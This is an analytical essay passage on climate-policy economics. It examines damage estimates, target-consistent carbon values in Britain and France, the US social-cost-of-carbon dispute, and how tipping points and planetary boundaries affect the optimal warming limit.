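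Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and changed their method. Their estimate of income lost by mid-century fell from 19% to 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty. The Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) put the damage at about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper in December 2025. They planned to submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Schötz said the revision still missed strong correlations between distant but economically linked regions.

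The retraction removes one argument for very high damage, but it does not affect the studies that put the optimum near 2°C. Hänsel, Glanemann and van der Wijst all used other damage estimates, although Levermann worked on both the retracted paper and Glanemann's study. Neal and colleagues used the retracted paper's equations as one of their three models, but they re-estimated them with national data from the World Bank, so the error in the regional data for Uzbekistan does not affect their estimates.

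### The case for lower damage

Other economists think the damage will be much smaller. Richard Tol, who has reviewed this literature several times, has argued that a century of climate change would affect welfare about as much as losing a year of economic growth. Neal and colleagues cite his 2024 survey as an example of more optimistic estimates.

One reason to expect less damage than the largest projections is that they often assume a hot year slows growth permanently, when it may reduce output without a lasting effect on growth. Bilal and Känzig say that comparable earlier studies imply a loss of 1–3% for each degree of permanent warming. Their own estimate is much higher, even though it assumes no permanent effect on growth.

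People can also adapt in ways that are hard to see in yearly weather data. A farmer can't change crops in response to one unexpectedly hot summer but may do so after ten. The model by Kahn and colleagues assumes that countries eventually adapt fully, which helps explain its low estimate. The evidence for such adaptation is mixed, and Bilal and Känzig find similar effects in earlier and later periods.

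Even the usual estimate of a 1–3% loss per degree does not clearly favour a high optimum. If losses rose in proportion to warming, they would reach 3–9% at 3°C. DICE-2023's standard estimate is at the bottom of that range and gives an optimum of 2.6°C, while damage at the top gives 1.9°C. Economists who reject the newest estimates as implausible can still disagree about whether limiting warming to 2°C is worth the cost.

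If damage is at the low end, a 2°C limit is too strict by cost-benefit standards. In a 2023 study by van der Wijst and colleagues, the low damage function justified little or no effort to cut emissions. The US Department of Energy (2025) argued for modest policies and presented Nordhaus's models as the best representation of mainstream economics. Nordhaus's earlier work supports modest policies better than DICE-2023 does, because the optimal policy in DICE-2023 prevents four times as much of the world's emissions in 2030 as current policy does.

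### Does agreement vindicate the limit?

The German advisory council derived its 2°C limit without using damage estimates, and later models that reach the same number do not make its half-degree margin less arbitrary. But those models weaken Nordhaus's complaint that a temperature target ignores costs, because a government that accepts their damage estimates can now defend the limit with several cost-benefit studies.

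Anyone who uses these studies as proof of the 2°C limit also has to accept that the optimal limit changes with the inputs. If damage of 6.7% at 3°C justifies 2°C, then damage of 2% makes the limit too strict, and Bilal and Känzig's estimate probably makes it too lax. Supporters of guardrails who believe nobody can estimate the harm at 3°C can't consistently rely on an estimate of it when it supports their limit.

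Another problem is that researchers know the political target when they choose which parts of a model to update. Hänsel and colleagues deliberately made few changes and listed what they left out. Of these omissions, tipping points and the growing scarcity of natural goods would probably push the optimum below 2°C, while poor cooperation between countries would raise the cost of reaching it. Their 2.0°C result therefore depends partly on which updates they chose to make.

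Selective updating does not fully explain the agreement, though. Van der Wijst and colleagues built their 2023 damage functions from models of individual sectors, and their medium estimate came close to Howard and Sterner's survey. This is useful evidence for medium damage, although the two approaches may share omissions. But their low and high estimates are also plausible enough to include, and these imply optima more than a degree apart. A limit derived through cost-benefit analysis is no more certain than the assumptions behind it.

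### Choosing without settling on one model

A government could look for a policy that does reasonably well under every damage estimate instead of choosing one estimate. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, from July 2026, applies minimax regret, the rule that Palmini proposed for endangered species. The researchers built 100 models from five damage functions, five social and economic futures, two climate models and different assumptions about carbon removal. They found the best policy for each model, then tested each policy in all 100.

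The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and removes carbon dioxide afterwards. Under this policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C, depending on which model is right. Across all the policies, the average peak is only moderately higher, at 2.6°C, but the worst combination of policy and model reaches 5°C.

It is strict because emitting too much usually causes a larger loss than emitting too little. When a policy exceeds the best level of cumulative emissions by 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the average regret is about four times as large as when it falls short by the same amount, and the largest regret is about 15 times as large. The biggest losses occur in models where warming slows economic growth.

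The researchers also treated all 100 models as equally likely and maximized average welfare. This policy reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later. But when they chose the policy with the smallest average regret, they again got 2050. With equal weights and the same units, minimizing average regret and maximizing average welfare select the same policy, so the gap must come from how the researchers weighted or measured the losses, or from the fact that they chose the robust policy from only 100 candidates. It is not evidence that concern about regret in itself requires faster cuts.

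The choice of models also matters because the set includes five estimates of damage but, as the researchers acknowledge, very few estimates of what emission cuts cost. The test is therefore much better at detecting the regret from too little climate policy than the regret from too much. The set also includes the growth-based damage function that gives absurdly large benefits to some cold countries, and functions of this kind produce the largest regrets.

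Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, makes the general case for this approach in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026). He objects to "dueling certitudes", in which each side draws firm conclusions from assumptions the other side rejects. His examples are the Department of Energy's 2025 report and one the US National Academies published two months later. The Department of Energy's report emphasizes the cost of cutting emissions and plays down the damage from climate change, while the National Academies' report describes the damage and does not discuss the cost.

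Manski is right that neither report gives a government enough information to choose a policy, though the comparison is a little unfair to the National Academies, whose committee had to answer only whether emissions endanger health and welfare. He also criticizes economists for publishing separate estimates with too much confidence instead of considering them together. He thinks averaging the models would not solve this, because nobody has a good basis for weighting them. He recommends minimax regret, which doesn't require weights. In earlier work with Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad, he applied it to disagreement about both climate models and discounting, and the results supported a discount rate of 2%. In DICE-2023, that rate gives an optimum of about 2.1°C.

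Minimax regret still requires someone to decide which models are credible enough to include, and a single extreme model can determine the result. An analyst applying the rule in 2024 might well have included the study by Kotz and colleagues, and the error in its Uzbek data could then have determined the recommended global policy. In an equally weighted average of 100 models, one faulty model would have had limited influence.

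## Carbon values in Britain and France: the price a fixed limit implies

A government that has adopted a climate limit must still make thousands of smaller decisions, such as whether to widen a road or subsidise heat pumps. Each one changes emissions slightly. To compare that change with the other costs and benefits, officials need a price for a tonne of carbon dioxide. In cost-benefit analysis that price is the social cost of carbon, but Britain and France instead derive a price from their climate targets.

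### How a limit produces a price

In the earlier two-curve example, which uses invented numbers, relaxing a 2°C limit slightly lowers abatement costs by 4% of output per degree and raises damage by 1.4%. The difference, 2.6% of output per degree, is the limit's shadow price. It applies only to small changes, and raising the limit to 3°C would save 3% of output in abatement and add 1.75% in damage, a net gain of only 1.25%.

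If damages at 3°C were 9% of output instead of 3.15%, the optimum would also be 2°C, so the shadow price would be zero.

The general method comes from the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Let *C*(*T*) be the cost of holding warming to *T*, *D*(*T*) the damage and *M* the limit. Instead of forbidding temperatures above *M*, the analyst adds a charge of *λ* per degree and minimizes:

*C*(*T*) + *D*(*T*) + *λ* × (*T* − *M*)

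The right charge is the one that makes a planner stop at *M* voluntarily. At that point a little more warming brings neither a gain nor a loss, so:

*λ* = abatement cost saved per extra degree − damage added per extra degree

Both rates are taken at *M*, which gives 4 − 1.4 = 2.6. If the difference is negative, the planner would stop below *M* even without the limit, so the limit has no shadow price.

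Cost-effectiveness analysis leaves out the damage term *D*(*T*), so its *λ* is the full 4%. British and French carbon values come from this kind of analysis. They measure the whole cost of the last emissions cut needed to meet the target, including any part that avoided damage would have justified. Adding a limit to a model that already counts damage also raises its carbon value, as in DICE-2023.

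### When a price can replace a limit

The equation also works in reverse. A planner who has no limit but counts a cost of 2.6% of output per degree on top of the damage will choose exactly 2°C. With well-behaved curves and known costs, every temperature limit therefore has a matching price, and vice versa.

A limit and a fixed price stop being interchangeable when costs differ from what was expected. If abatement costs twice as much, the limit still holds warming at 2°C, but the shadow price rises from 2.6% to 6.6% of output per degree. If the planner instead keeps the price at 2.6%, warming rises to 2.85°C. The fixed price thus protects the economy from surprises about cost by letting warming change. A penalty that grows with the size of the overshoot falls between a limit and a fixed price.

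A price also works badly when the cost curve is nearly straight. If each degree of warming cost 4% of output to prevent and damage did not count, a charge slightly above 4% would stop all warming and one slightly below would stop none, so no charge would reliably hold warming at 2°C.

People who support a limit may reject the valuation it implies. An economist can infer from *TVA v. Hill* that the snail darter was worth at least the cost of abandoning the Tellico Dam, but the Supreme Court never made that judgement. The shadow price is what a limit costs at the margin. It does not establish that the cost is worth paying, although anyone who knows the figure and keeps the limit has in effect decided that it is.

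### Britain's change of method

British officials valued emissions by the damage they cause until 2009, when a government review replaced these figures with "target-consistent" ones. These set the value of a tonne at the marginal abatement cost, which is the cost of cutting the last and most expensive tonne needed to meet the country's targets. The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) kept this method because it relies less on uncertain damage estimates and fits the legal duty to reach net zero by 2050.

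The argument is strongest when the target actually limits emissions. Suppose a new runway adds a million tonnes of emissions a year. If national emissions can't exceed a fixed total, someone else has to cut a million tonnes more, and the cost of those cuts is the true cost of the runway's emissions. But if the government would miss its target instead, the extra tonnes stay in the air, and the harm they do is a better measure of their cost.

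The 2021 review based its values on the IPCC's scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little overshoot. Their median carbon price for 2040 was £326 a tonne in 2020 prices. The review assumed that the price grows by 1.5% a year before and after 2040, which gives about £260 for 2025 (326/1.015¹⁵) and £378 for 2050. It added a range of 50% above and below these values.

Other choices would have produced very different figures. The government's model of a global carbon market put the 2040 price at £576, which would have made the 2025 value about £460. The choice of a slow growth rate also raised the early values. The British series gives £280 for 2030, while the median price in the IPCC scenarios for that year was £163. The government justified the flatter path by noting that Britain's targets require earlier cuts than the global scenarios do, but it conceded that a given temperature target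 does not imply a single price path. Its method avoids the uncertainty about damage, but uncertainty about abatement costs is also large.

The series has since changed only with inflation, as the Scottish Government's *Scottish City Region and Growth Deals* guidance confirms. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives the values as £273 for 2025 and £398 for 2050 in 2022 prices. The Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) gives them as £281 and £409 in 2023 prices. The government promised in 2021 to review the values every five years, so a review is due in 2026.

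### Can the price justify the target?

Most of the official economic case for net zero now depends on these values. In June 2026 the UK government proposed to cut emissions to 87% below 1990 levels by 2040. Evans (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that the government's impact assessment found a net benefit of £865 billion over 25 years, compared with abandoning net zero. The largest item was £1,495 billion of avoided climate damage.

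Following Treasury guidance, the assessment calculates this item by multiplying the tonnes saved by the target-consistent value, so despite its name it is not an estimate of damage. Without the item, the proposal would have a net cost of £630 billion. The proposal breaks even if a tonne is valued at about 42% of the official value, or roughly £115 in 2025. Even the low official series is high enough for that, and so would be a social cost of carbon from DICE-2023 with a discount rate of 2%.

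The larger problem is that using these carbon values to justify the target is circular, because they are derived from the target. If Parliament adopted a stricter target, the value of a tonne would rise, and every tonne saved would seem to bring a larger benefit.

The Climate Change Committee, which advises the government on targets, has the same difficulty. It estimates that its path to net zero brings benefits worth 3.3 times the costs. But it used the official carbon values to choose measures, and generally left out those that cost more per tonne than these values. The carbon savings from most measures were therefore certain to be worth at least what the measures cost.

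The committee acknowledges that target-consistent values do not directly include the harm from emissions, but says they reflect it indirectly because climate science justifies the targets. It also repeated the calculation with Canada's lower, damage-based values. In all its tests, including this one, the benefits were at least 1.8 times the costs. The test with Canada's values is better evidence for net zero than the headline ratio because it does not assume the target, though it depends on the kind of damage estimate that Britain stopped using in 2009.

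### The French commissions

A series of expert reports has derived France's carbon values from its emissions targets. The economist Alain Quinet has chaired the commissions behind them since 2008, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *Alain Quinet*. The 2008 report, written when France aimed to cut its emissions by three-quarters by 2050, valued a tonne in 2030 at €100. The 2019 report assumed net zero by 2050 and raised the figure to €250. In *What Value Do We Attach to Climate Action?*, Quinet explains that carbon neutrality calls for higher values than earlier targets did.

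In the two-curve example, tightening the limit from 2°C to 1.5°C raises the marginal abatement cost from 4% to 5% of output per degree, even though the damage curve stays the same.

A third report followed in March 2025. OFCE (2025), a French economic research institute, explains that the government had tightened its 2030 goal from a 40% to a 50% cut in gross emissions compared with 1990. The commission therefore raised the starting value to €256 a tonne. According to de La Brosse (2026), the commission expects the value to reach €300 in 2030 and €563 by 2050.

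The long-run value has fallen from the €775 that the 2019 report gave for 2050. De La Brosse notes that stricter targets raise the value, while cheaper and more effective clean technology lowers it. In May 2025 the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2025), a government planning body, announced that the official reference values would change to match the new report.

France Stratégie's *The new trajectory for the value of climate action* (2025) describes the carbon value as a planning tool for ordering emission cuts and assessing investments. A project that saves carbon for less than €256 a tonne is worth starting now, while one that costs €400 should wait until the value has risen or the technology has become cheaper. Neither country treats the value as a recommended tax, and governments decide separately whether to use a tax, a subsidy or a regulation.

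The Climate Change Committee found only two G7 countries, Canada and Germany, that endorse damage-based values for judging policies. The table compares the four countries.

| Country | Basis of the value | Value of a tonne in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cost of meeting targets | £409 (range £205–£614) |
| France | Cost of meeting targets | €563 |
| Canada | Damage | £166–£390 |
| Germany | Damage | £355–£881 |

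The method alone doesn't determine whether the value is high or low. Germany's damage-based range extends well above the British one, and published estimates of the social cost of carbon in 2050 vary even more, from £72 to £945 in a survey the committee cites.

### The American dispute

The United States long based its carbon values on estimates of climate damage. An interagency group published an interim value of $51 a tonne in 2021, using a 3% discount rate. The Environmental Protection Agency raised the value to $190 in 2023, using a 2% rate and newer damage estimates. Meanwhile, economists argued about whether the country should use such values at all.

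In *Net Zero Carbon Prices*, Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020) proposed setting a carbon tax by working back from a target. The government first chooses a year for net zero and a path for emissions, such as a straight line. It then uses a model to estimate the tax that would keep emissions on that path for the next ten years, alongside other policies such as efficiency standards. It repeats this regularly as new information arrives.

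For the United States, this gave a 2025 price of $32 a tonne for net zero in 2060, $52 for 2050 and $93 for 2040. The 2030 prices were about twice as high. *Net zero-consistent carbon pricing*, published by Springer Nature Research Communities, says the researchers merely formalized what policymakers had already worked out, and gives Britain as an example. The researchers' prices are much lower than Britain's, partly because other policies also cut emissions and partly because America still had many coal power stations that it could replace cheaply.

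Kaufman and colleagues objected that estimates of the social cost of carbon run from below zero to above $2,000 a tonne, which gives legislators little help. But the IPCC figures they cite for the 2030 price consistent with 1.5°C also vary widely, from $135 to $6,050. Their own range is narrower because they used a single model and looked only ten years ahead. The short horizon is sensible, since nobody knows what clean technology will cost in 2050. But the choice of year for net zero still changes the price threefold, so much of the disagreement shifts from the discount rate to the date, which voters can at least discuss.

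Stern and Stiglitz go further in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (Roosevelt Institute, 2022). They call the 2021 figures unreliable, because the results change so much with the assumptions, and too low to move policy towards the agreed targets. They argue that once a government has committed to a target, the remaining task is to meet it efficiently, and they recommend using target-based prices as a benchmark for damage-based ones.

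They are right to complain that the figures are unreliable, but their complaint that the figures are too low to reach the targets assumes that the targets are right. If a tonne of CO2 really did only $51 of harm, and that was too little to justify net zero, this would count against the target rather than the estimate.

Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) make roughly this argument in *Keep Climate Policy Focused on the Social Cost of Carbon*. They object that a target-based price reflects only the cost of meeting a politically chosen goal and ignores the benefits of avoiding damage. They argue that weighing costs against benefits helps governments avoid the worst outcome, which is spending trillions of dollars without solving the problem. They want governments to update the social cost of carbon instead of abandoning it.

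The disagreement depends partly on whether the government already weighed the harm from climate change when it chose its target. If it did, using a damage-based value means reconsidering that choice for every new road. But if the target was only a political compromise, using a target-based value repeats any mistake in the target in the appraisal of every project. It also matters whether the target is binding. The argument about the runway works for Britain because its carbon budgets have legal force. No comparable law capped American emissions, so emitting an extra tonne there usually raised total emissions by a tonne, which made a damage-based value the better choice for the United States.

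Since 2025 the US federal government has largely stopped using any carbon value. President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy*, signed on 20 January 2025, disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. In May the White House budget office told agencies to leave such figures out of their analyses unless a law plainly required them. Leaving the value out has the same effect as setting it at zero, although neither side of the dispute believes emissions are harmless.

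A carbon value based on a legal target is better protected than one based on an executive estimate, but a legislature can repeal the target. Evans notes that two British opposition parties, the Conservatives and Reform UK, have pledged to abandon the 2050 goal. Without that goal, Britain's current carbon values would lose their basis.

### Early cuts and late cuts

The two methods also differ over when to cut emissions. Suppose the world has to cut 100 billion tonnes in total and can do so now or 30 years from now. In each period, the cost of cutting another tonne starts at zero and rises by $1 for every billion tonnes cut. At a discount rate of about 3.7%, a dollar spent in 30 years counts for a third of a dollar spent now.

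A planner who considers only the limit cuts 25 billion tonnes now and 75 billion later. The last tonne costs $25 now and $75 later. Later costs count at one-third, so the $75 also counts as $25, and moving a tonne between the periods saves nothing.

Now suppose that each tonne emitted early instead of late does $20 of harm in the meantime. The planner then cuts 40 billion tonnes now and 60 billion later. The planner spends $40 to cut the last early tonne, $20 of it to avoid the harm and $20 to avoid a later cut that would have cost $60. The total cut is the same, but more of it comes early, and the price starts higher and rises more slowly.

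| | Limit alone | Limit plus damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cut now (billion tonnes) | 25 | 40 |
| Cut in 30 years (billion tonnes) | 75 | 60 |
| Price now | $25 | $40 |
| Price in 30 years | $75 | $60 |

If only 60 billion tonnes of emissions are left to cut in the later period, the planner who ignores damage also has to remove 15 billion tonnes from the air, while the other planner needs no carbon removal. The delay may also push the temperature above the limit for a time.

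When the limit alone determines the price, the price rises at the discount rate, a pattern economists call the Hotelling rule. France's values roughly follow this rule, rising by about 3.2% a year. Britain's rise by only 1.5% a year, while the Treasury discounts future benefits at 3.5%. In present-value terms, a tonne saved in 2025 is therefore worth £281, but a tonne saved in 2050 is worth only £173. The flatter British path favours early cuts, much as counting damage would.

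Coppens and Venmans measured the effect in a model fitted to more than 100 published scenarios. All the paths they compared for the stricter target reach 1.5°C in 2100. The cost-benefit path peaks at 1.60°C and uses almost no net carbon removal. The path under a limit that applies only in 2100 peaks at 1.70°C, or at 1.65°C when modest damage is added to the calculation.

The worst of Coppens and Venmans's targets, the cap on the heat-trapping effect of greenhouse gases, leads to peak warming of 1.73°C and large net removals late in the century. The heat-trapping effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide fades over time, but the warming it causes hardly does, so the cap makes delaying emissions cuts look easier than it is. Coppens and Venmans conclude that these large late removals result from how modellers write the limit and are never optimal.

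Forbidding any overshoot of 1.5°C is not a good solution either. In the model, the world has already warmed by 1.2°C and another 0.2°C is on the way, so avoiding overshoot would require scrapping equipment at enormous cost. The 2°C target leaves more time, and none of the paths to it overshoot. But the cost-benefit path has lower emissions than the others until 2060.

In *Net zero-emission pathways reduce the physical and economic risks of climate change*, Drouet, Bosetti and colleagues used nine larger models to estimate the harm from delay. In half of the runs, cumulative emissions had to meet a budget only by 2100, so the world could exceed it and remove the excess later. In the other half, cumulative emissions had to stay within the same budget until net emissions reached zero, and net emissions then had to stay at zero.

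In the 1.5°C examples, the delay raises peak warming by 0.04–0.16°C. The median number of heatwave days in the worst year of the century rises from 5.6 to 6.6. Overshoot adds at most 3.5 cm to a sea-level rise of about 72 cm by 2200. These effects are small compared with the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C, but the chance of extreme outcomes rises more than the median does. After mid-century, the delayed paths also have higher abatement costs, so later generations pay more as well as suffering more damage.

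Much of the delay comes from discounting. With no discounting, the planner in the two-period example would cut 50 billion tonnes in each period even without counting damage. Coppens and Venmans cite Johannes Emmerling and colleagues, who recommend a lower discount rate for this reason. A lower rate would bring cuts forward without a damage estimate, but it would also reopen the ethical dispute over discounting, which a fixed limit does not avoid.

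### Counting damage below the limit

Coppens and Venmans point out that adding climate damage to a model with a limit is mathematically the same as adding a limit to a cost-benefit model. Michael Sureth, Matthias Kalkuhl, Ottmar Edenhofer and Johan Rockström developed this combination into a general account of environmental limits in 2023. In their approach, described in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *A new approach to assessing policies in the climate crisis* (2023), the government chooses the policy with the highest welfare among those that respect the limit, and the calculation includes any climate damage that researchers can document well.

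The difference is largest when cutting emissions becomes cheap. Suppose new technology reduces abatement costs in the two-curve example by three-quarters. At 2°C, another degree of warming would then save only 1% of output but still add 1.4% in damage. A carbon value derived from the limit alone would fall to 1%, less than the damage, and would not justify further cuts. A planner who also counted damage would keep cutting emissions until warming was held to about 1.7°C. Target-consistent values have this weakness wherever clean technology gets cheaper faster than the government tightens its target.

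Edenhofer argues that the combination also presents climate policy as an economic trade-off rather than a demand of natural science. That is true below the limit, but the limit itself needs a separate justification. In this approach, the justification comes from harms that nobody can price reliably, such as abrupt changes in the Earth system.

The approach therefore requires clearly separating the harms counted in the damage estimate from those the limit is meant to prevent. DICE-2023's damage function, for example, already includes a loss from tipping points. A government that combined this function with a limit meant to prevent the same tipping points would count part of the risk twice and make deeper early cuts than it intended.

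## Tipping points and planetary boundaries as grounds for a hard limit

Edenhofer and his colleagues want a limit on warming to prevent abrupt changes in the Earth system, but such changes could also justify a limit on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that sustains itself and is hard to reverse. If damage jumps when warming crosses such a threshold, the best policy may be to stop just short of it, much as the safe minimum standard keeps a species' population large enough to recover.

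In the two-curve example, stopping at 2°C costs 1.25% of output more than stopping at the optimum of 2.96°C. Now suppose damage jumps by a fixed amount when warming passes 2°C. A planner who goes past that point does best to continue to 2.96°C, so stopping at 2°C is best if the jump exceeds 1.25% of output. If the jump is 5%, the planner stays at 2°C even if cutting emissions costs twice as much as expected, and so behaves like someone with a fixed limit over a wide range of costs.

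This works only if the threshold exists, people know where it is, and the jump is large and lasting.

### Where the thresholds may lie

The physical case for a threshold is fairly good for the Greenland ice sheet. Nordhaus (2018), in *Global Melting*, explains that melting causes more melting by lowering the ice surface into warmer air and by uncovering bare land, which absorbs about 80% of sunlight, compared with 20% for snow. One study he reviews found that, under the pre-industrial climate, the ice sheet could be stable at about 100%, 80% or 20% of its present volume. If the ice shrank far enough, it would therefore not grow back to its old size even if the temperature returned to pre-industrial levels.

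Estimates of the critical temperatures vary widely. The coral figures in the table come from *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025). The others come from a 2022 assessment led by David Armstrong McKay, who also helped edit the 2025 report.

| System | Best estimate of threshold | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C | 1.0–1.5°C |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C |
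| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C |

The Potsdam Institute's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*, a summary of the 2025 report, puts warming so far at 1.3–1.4°C, already past the estimated threshold for the reefs. Both ice sheets may reach theirs just above 1.5°C. The estimated threshold for the Atlantic circulation may be too high, since recent modelling suggests it could collapse sooner than experts had thought, according to The Ecologist's *A point of no return on climate*.

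A limit safely below all these ranges would now require cooling the planet. The 2°C limit is above the best estimates of the tipping points for the reefs and both ice sheets, so it can't be justified by claiming that everything below it is safe.

Temperature may also be the wrong quantity to limit. Nordhaus argues that Greenland's tipping point depends on the volume of ice left, not on temperature. The ice melts slowly, so the world could exceed the critical temperature for a century or two and still save the ice sheet by cooling before too much had melted. He suggests thinking in degree-years, which measure both how far and for how long the temperature exceeds the critical level. Corals die within a few hot seasons, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

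### An uncertain threshold is a rising hazard

Suppose the jump in the two-curve example is still 5% of output, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1°C and 4°C. Each extra degree in that range then adds a one-in-three chance of crossing it, or an expected loss of about 1.7% of output, so expected damage no longer jumps at any point. The planner stops at about 2.35°C and accepts a 45% chance of tipping. If abatement costs double, the planner allows about 3.05°C of warming and a 68% chance of tipping.

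To avoid the risk entirely, the planner would have to stop at 1°C, which is optimal only if the jump is at least 16% of output. If the planner knew the threshold was at 1°C, a jump of 5.2% would be enough. Knowing that the threshold lies within a narrow range has almost the same effect. If it must lie between 1.9°C and 2.1°C, a 5% jump is enough to make the planner stop at 1.9°C.

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016), model tipping as a yearly hazard. The chance that a given system tips in a given year is:

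*p* = 1 − exp(−*b* × (*T* − 1))

Here *T* is warming in degrees Celsius, and *p* is zero below 1°C. For the Atlantic circulation, *b* is 0.00063. At 2°C the chance is about 0.063% a year, or 6% over a century, and at 3°C it is nearly 12% over a century. The risk recurs every year even if the temperature holds steady, so time spent at a high temperature matters as well as the peak.

This describes our ignorance as much as the physics. The real circulation may well have a sharp threshold, but a planner who doesn't know where it is can respond only to the probabilities. Chance variations in the climate could also make a system tip somewhat earlier or later than its underlying threshold implies.

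### Planetary boundaries

Johan Rockström and colleagues dealt with this uncertainty differently in 2009, when they proposed planetary boundaries for nine natural systems that support human life, including the climate, the oceans and biodiversity. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research explains that a boundary can mark a particular tipping point or the lower edge of a "danger zone". When researchers can't measure the state of a system directly, they use a substitute, such as tree cover for the health of the living world.

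The climate boundary is 350 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. Evidence from the distant past suggests that the Earth was largely free of ice until the concentration fell below 450 ppm, give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues concluded that the large polar ice sheets have a critical threshold between 350 and 550 ppm, and set the boundary at the bottom of that range. They also set a limit of one watt per square metre on the extra heat that human activity traps.

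If doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by 3°C, 350 ppm corresponds to about 1.0°C of warming and 550 ppm to 2.9°C. The evidence therefore leaves the threshold uncertain by almost two degrees, and choosing the bottom of the range is a judgement about how much risk to accept. The German council's window was more lenient, allowing a long-run concentration of 429 ppm.

Rockström's choice is reasonable if any chance of losing the ice sheets is intolerable. An optimizing planner would make the same choice only if the jump in damage were very large, as the 16% figure in the example illustrates. The carbon dioxide concentration had passed 350 ppm about two decades before the boundary was published, so respecting it means removing carbon dioxide from the air as well as ending emissions.

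Later revisions kept the 350 ppm figure. In 2015 Will Steffen and colleagues narrowed the danger zone to 350–450 ppm by lowering its upper end, which makes the boundary easier to defend. Katherine Richardson and colleagues assessed all nine systems in 2023 and found that people had pushed six past their boundaries. A 2025 update added ocean acidification as the seventh. These counts don't measure how much harm each breach causes, and some of the boundaries aren't tied to a known global tipping point.

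### What tipping points do to the optimum

Cai and colleagues added five tipping points to the 2013 version of DICE. They took the hazards from an expert survey and chose the damages themselves, which they call the most debatable part of the model. The first column of the table applies their formula to a century at 2°C, leaving out the effect of one tipping point on another.

| System | Chance of tipping in a century at 2°C | Years for the full effect | Final loss (% of output) |
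|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation collapses | 6% | 50 | 15 |
| Greenland ice sheet melts | 17% | 1,500 | 10 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 10% | 500 | 5 |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 15% | 50 | 5 |
| El Niño becomes more persistent | 5% | 50 | 10 |

If all five tipped, world output would eventually be 38% lower. But most have only a small chance of tipping and the ice melts slowly, so the expected loss from tipping in the main run is only 0.53% of output in 2100 and 1.89% in 2200.

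The optimal policy nevertheless changes drastically. The social cost of carbon for 2010 rises from $15 to $116 a tonne, emissions end by 2050, and warming levels off at about 1.4°C instead of approaching 3°C by 2100. The chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 falls from 46% to 11%, but even under this policy it reaches 29% by 2200.

Tipping points account for only part of the rise to $116. Cai and colleagues also changed how the planner values risk and time:

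| Social cost of carbon in 2010 | No tipping points | Five tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Original DICE preferences | $15 | $28 |
| New preferences | $36 | $116 |

DICE uses one number, *η*, both for how averse people are to risk and for how heavily to discount the income of a richer future. Cai and colleagues used two separate numbers, raising the one for risk aversion from 1.45 to 3.066 and lowering the one for discounting from 1.45 to 0.67. In the earlier Ramsey example, the change to the discounting number lowers the discount rate from 4.4% to 2.8%.

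Their own test suggests that the decision to avert tipping points depends more on discounting than on the high risk aversion they call crucial. When they changed *η* to 0.67 for both risk aversion and discounting, which makes the planner less averse to risk than in DICE, the social cost of carbon rose to $104. Raising risk aversion added the last $12. Someone who rejects the lower discount rate on Nordhaus's grounds would get $28, which is nearly double the original but far too low to stop warming at 1.4°C.

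The model also lets emissions fall instantly by more than half, and its oceans absorb too much carbon, so cuts are more effective in the model than they would be in reality. But the result holds under large changes to the tipping points themselves. Varying their damages and the speed of the transitions gives a range of $50 to $166.

After a system tips, the planner usually has less reason to cut emissions because that harm is no longer avoidable, which is awkward for anyone who wants a planner to treat these thresholds as limits. Greenland is an exception. Its meltwater makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely, so the social cost of carbon rises sharply to reflect the value of preventing that collapse. If the circulation collapses anyway, the social cost of carbon falls.

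*Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models three other kinds of tipping point: one makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide, another weakens the oceans and forests that absorb it, and a third directly increases economic damage. The planner in the model doesn't know where the thresholds are and has to weigh the possible positions. In the published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), the three together nearly double the optimal carbon tax and lower the optimal peak warming by about 1°C. They also raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

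Cai and colleagues note that warming in that study still peaks at just under 3°C. They object that the study has the climate's sensitivity and the carbon sinks change instantly, which is physically doubtful, and that its likelihoods are arbitrary. Both studies give good reason for stricter policy than DICE produces without tipping points, but the difference between 1.4°C and almost 3°C comes largely from assumptions that no observation of a tipping point has tested.

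### A loss that lasts for ever but arrives slowly

Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by more than 7 metres, and Nordhaus concluded that its loss should count as irreversible. In his simulations, the ice regrows less than a tenth as fast as it melts, even if people cool the planet back to its pre-industrial temperature. He added a small model of the ice sheet to the 2016 version of DICE and assumed that each metre of sea-level rise costs 1% of world output, so losing the whole ice sheet would cost about 7% of output every year.

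Including damage from Greenland hardly changed the social cost of carbon. With DICE's usual discounting, it accounts for 13 cents of the total of about $31 a tonne. The share reaches 5% only if the ice melts twice as fast and the discount rate is 0.1%. *Economics of the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet* (2019), the journal version, explains that the effect is small because the ice melts slowly and the damage is far in the future. Without climate policy, the ice sheet takes about eight centuries to lose half its volume. At a discount rate of 3%, a loss of $1,000 five centuries from now counts as less than a tenth of a cent today.

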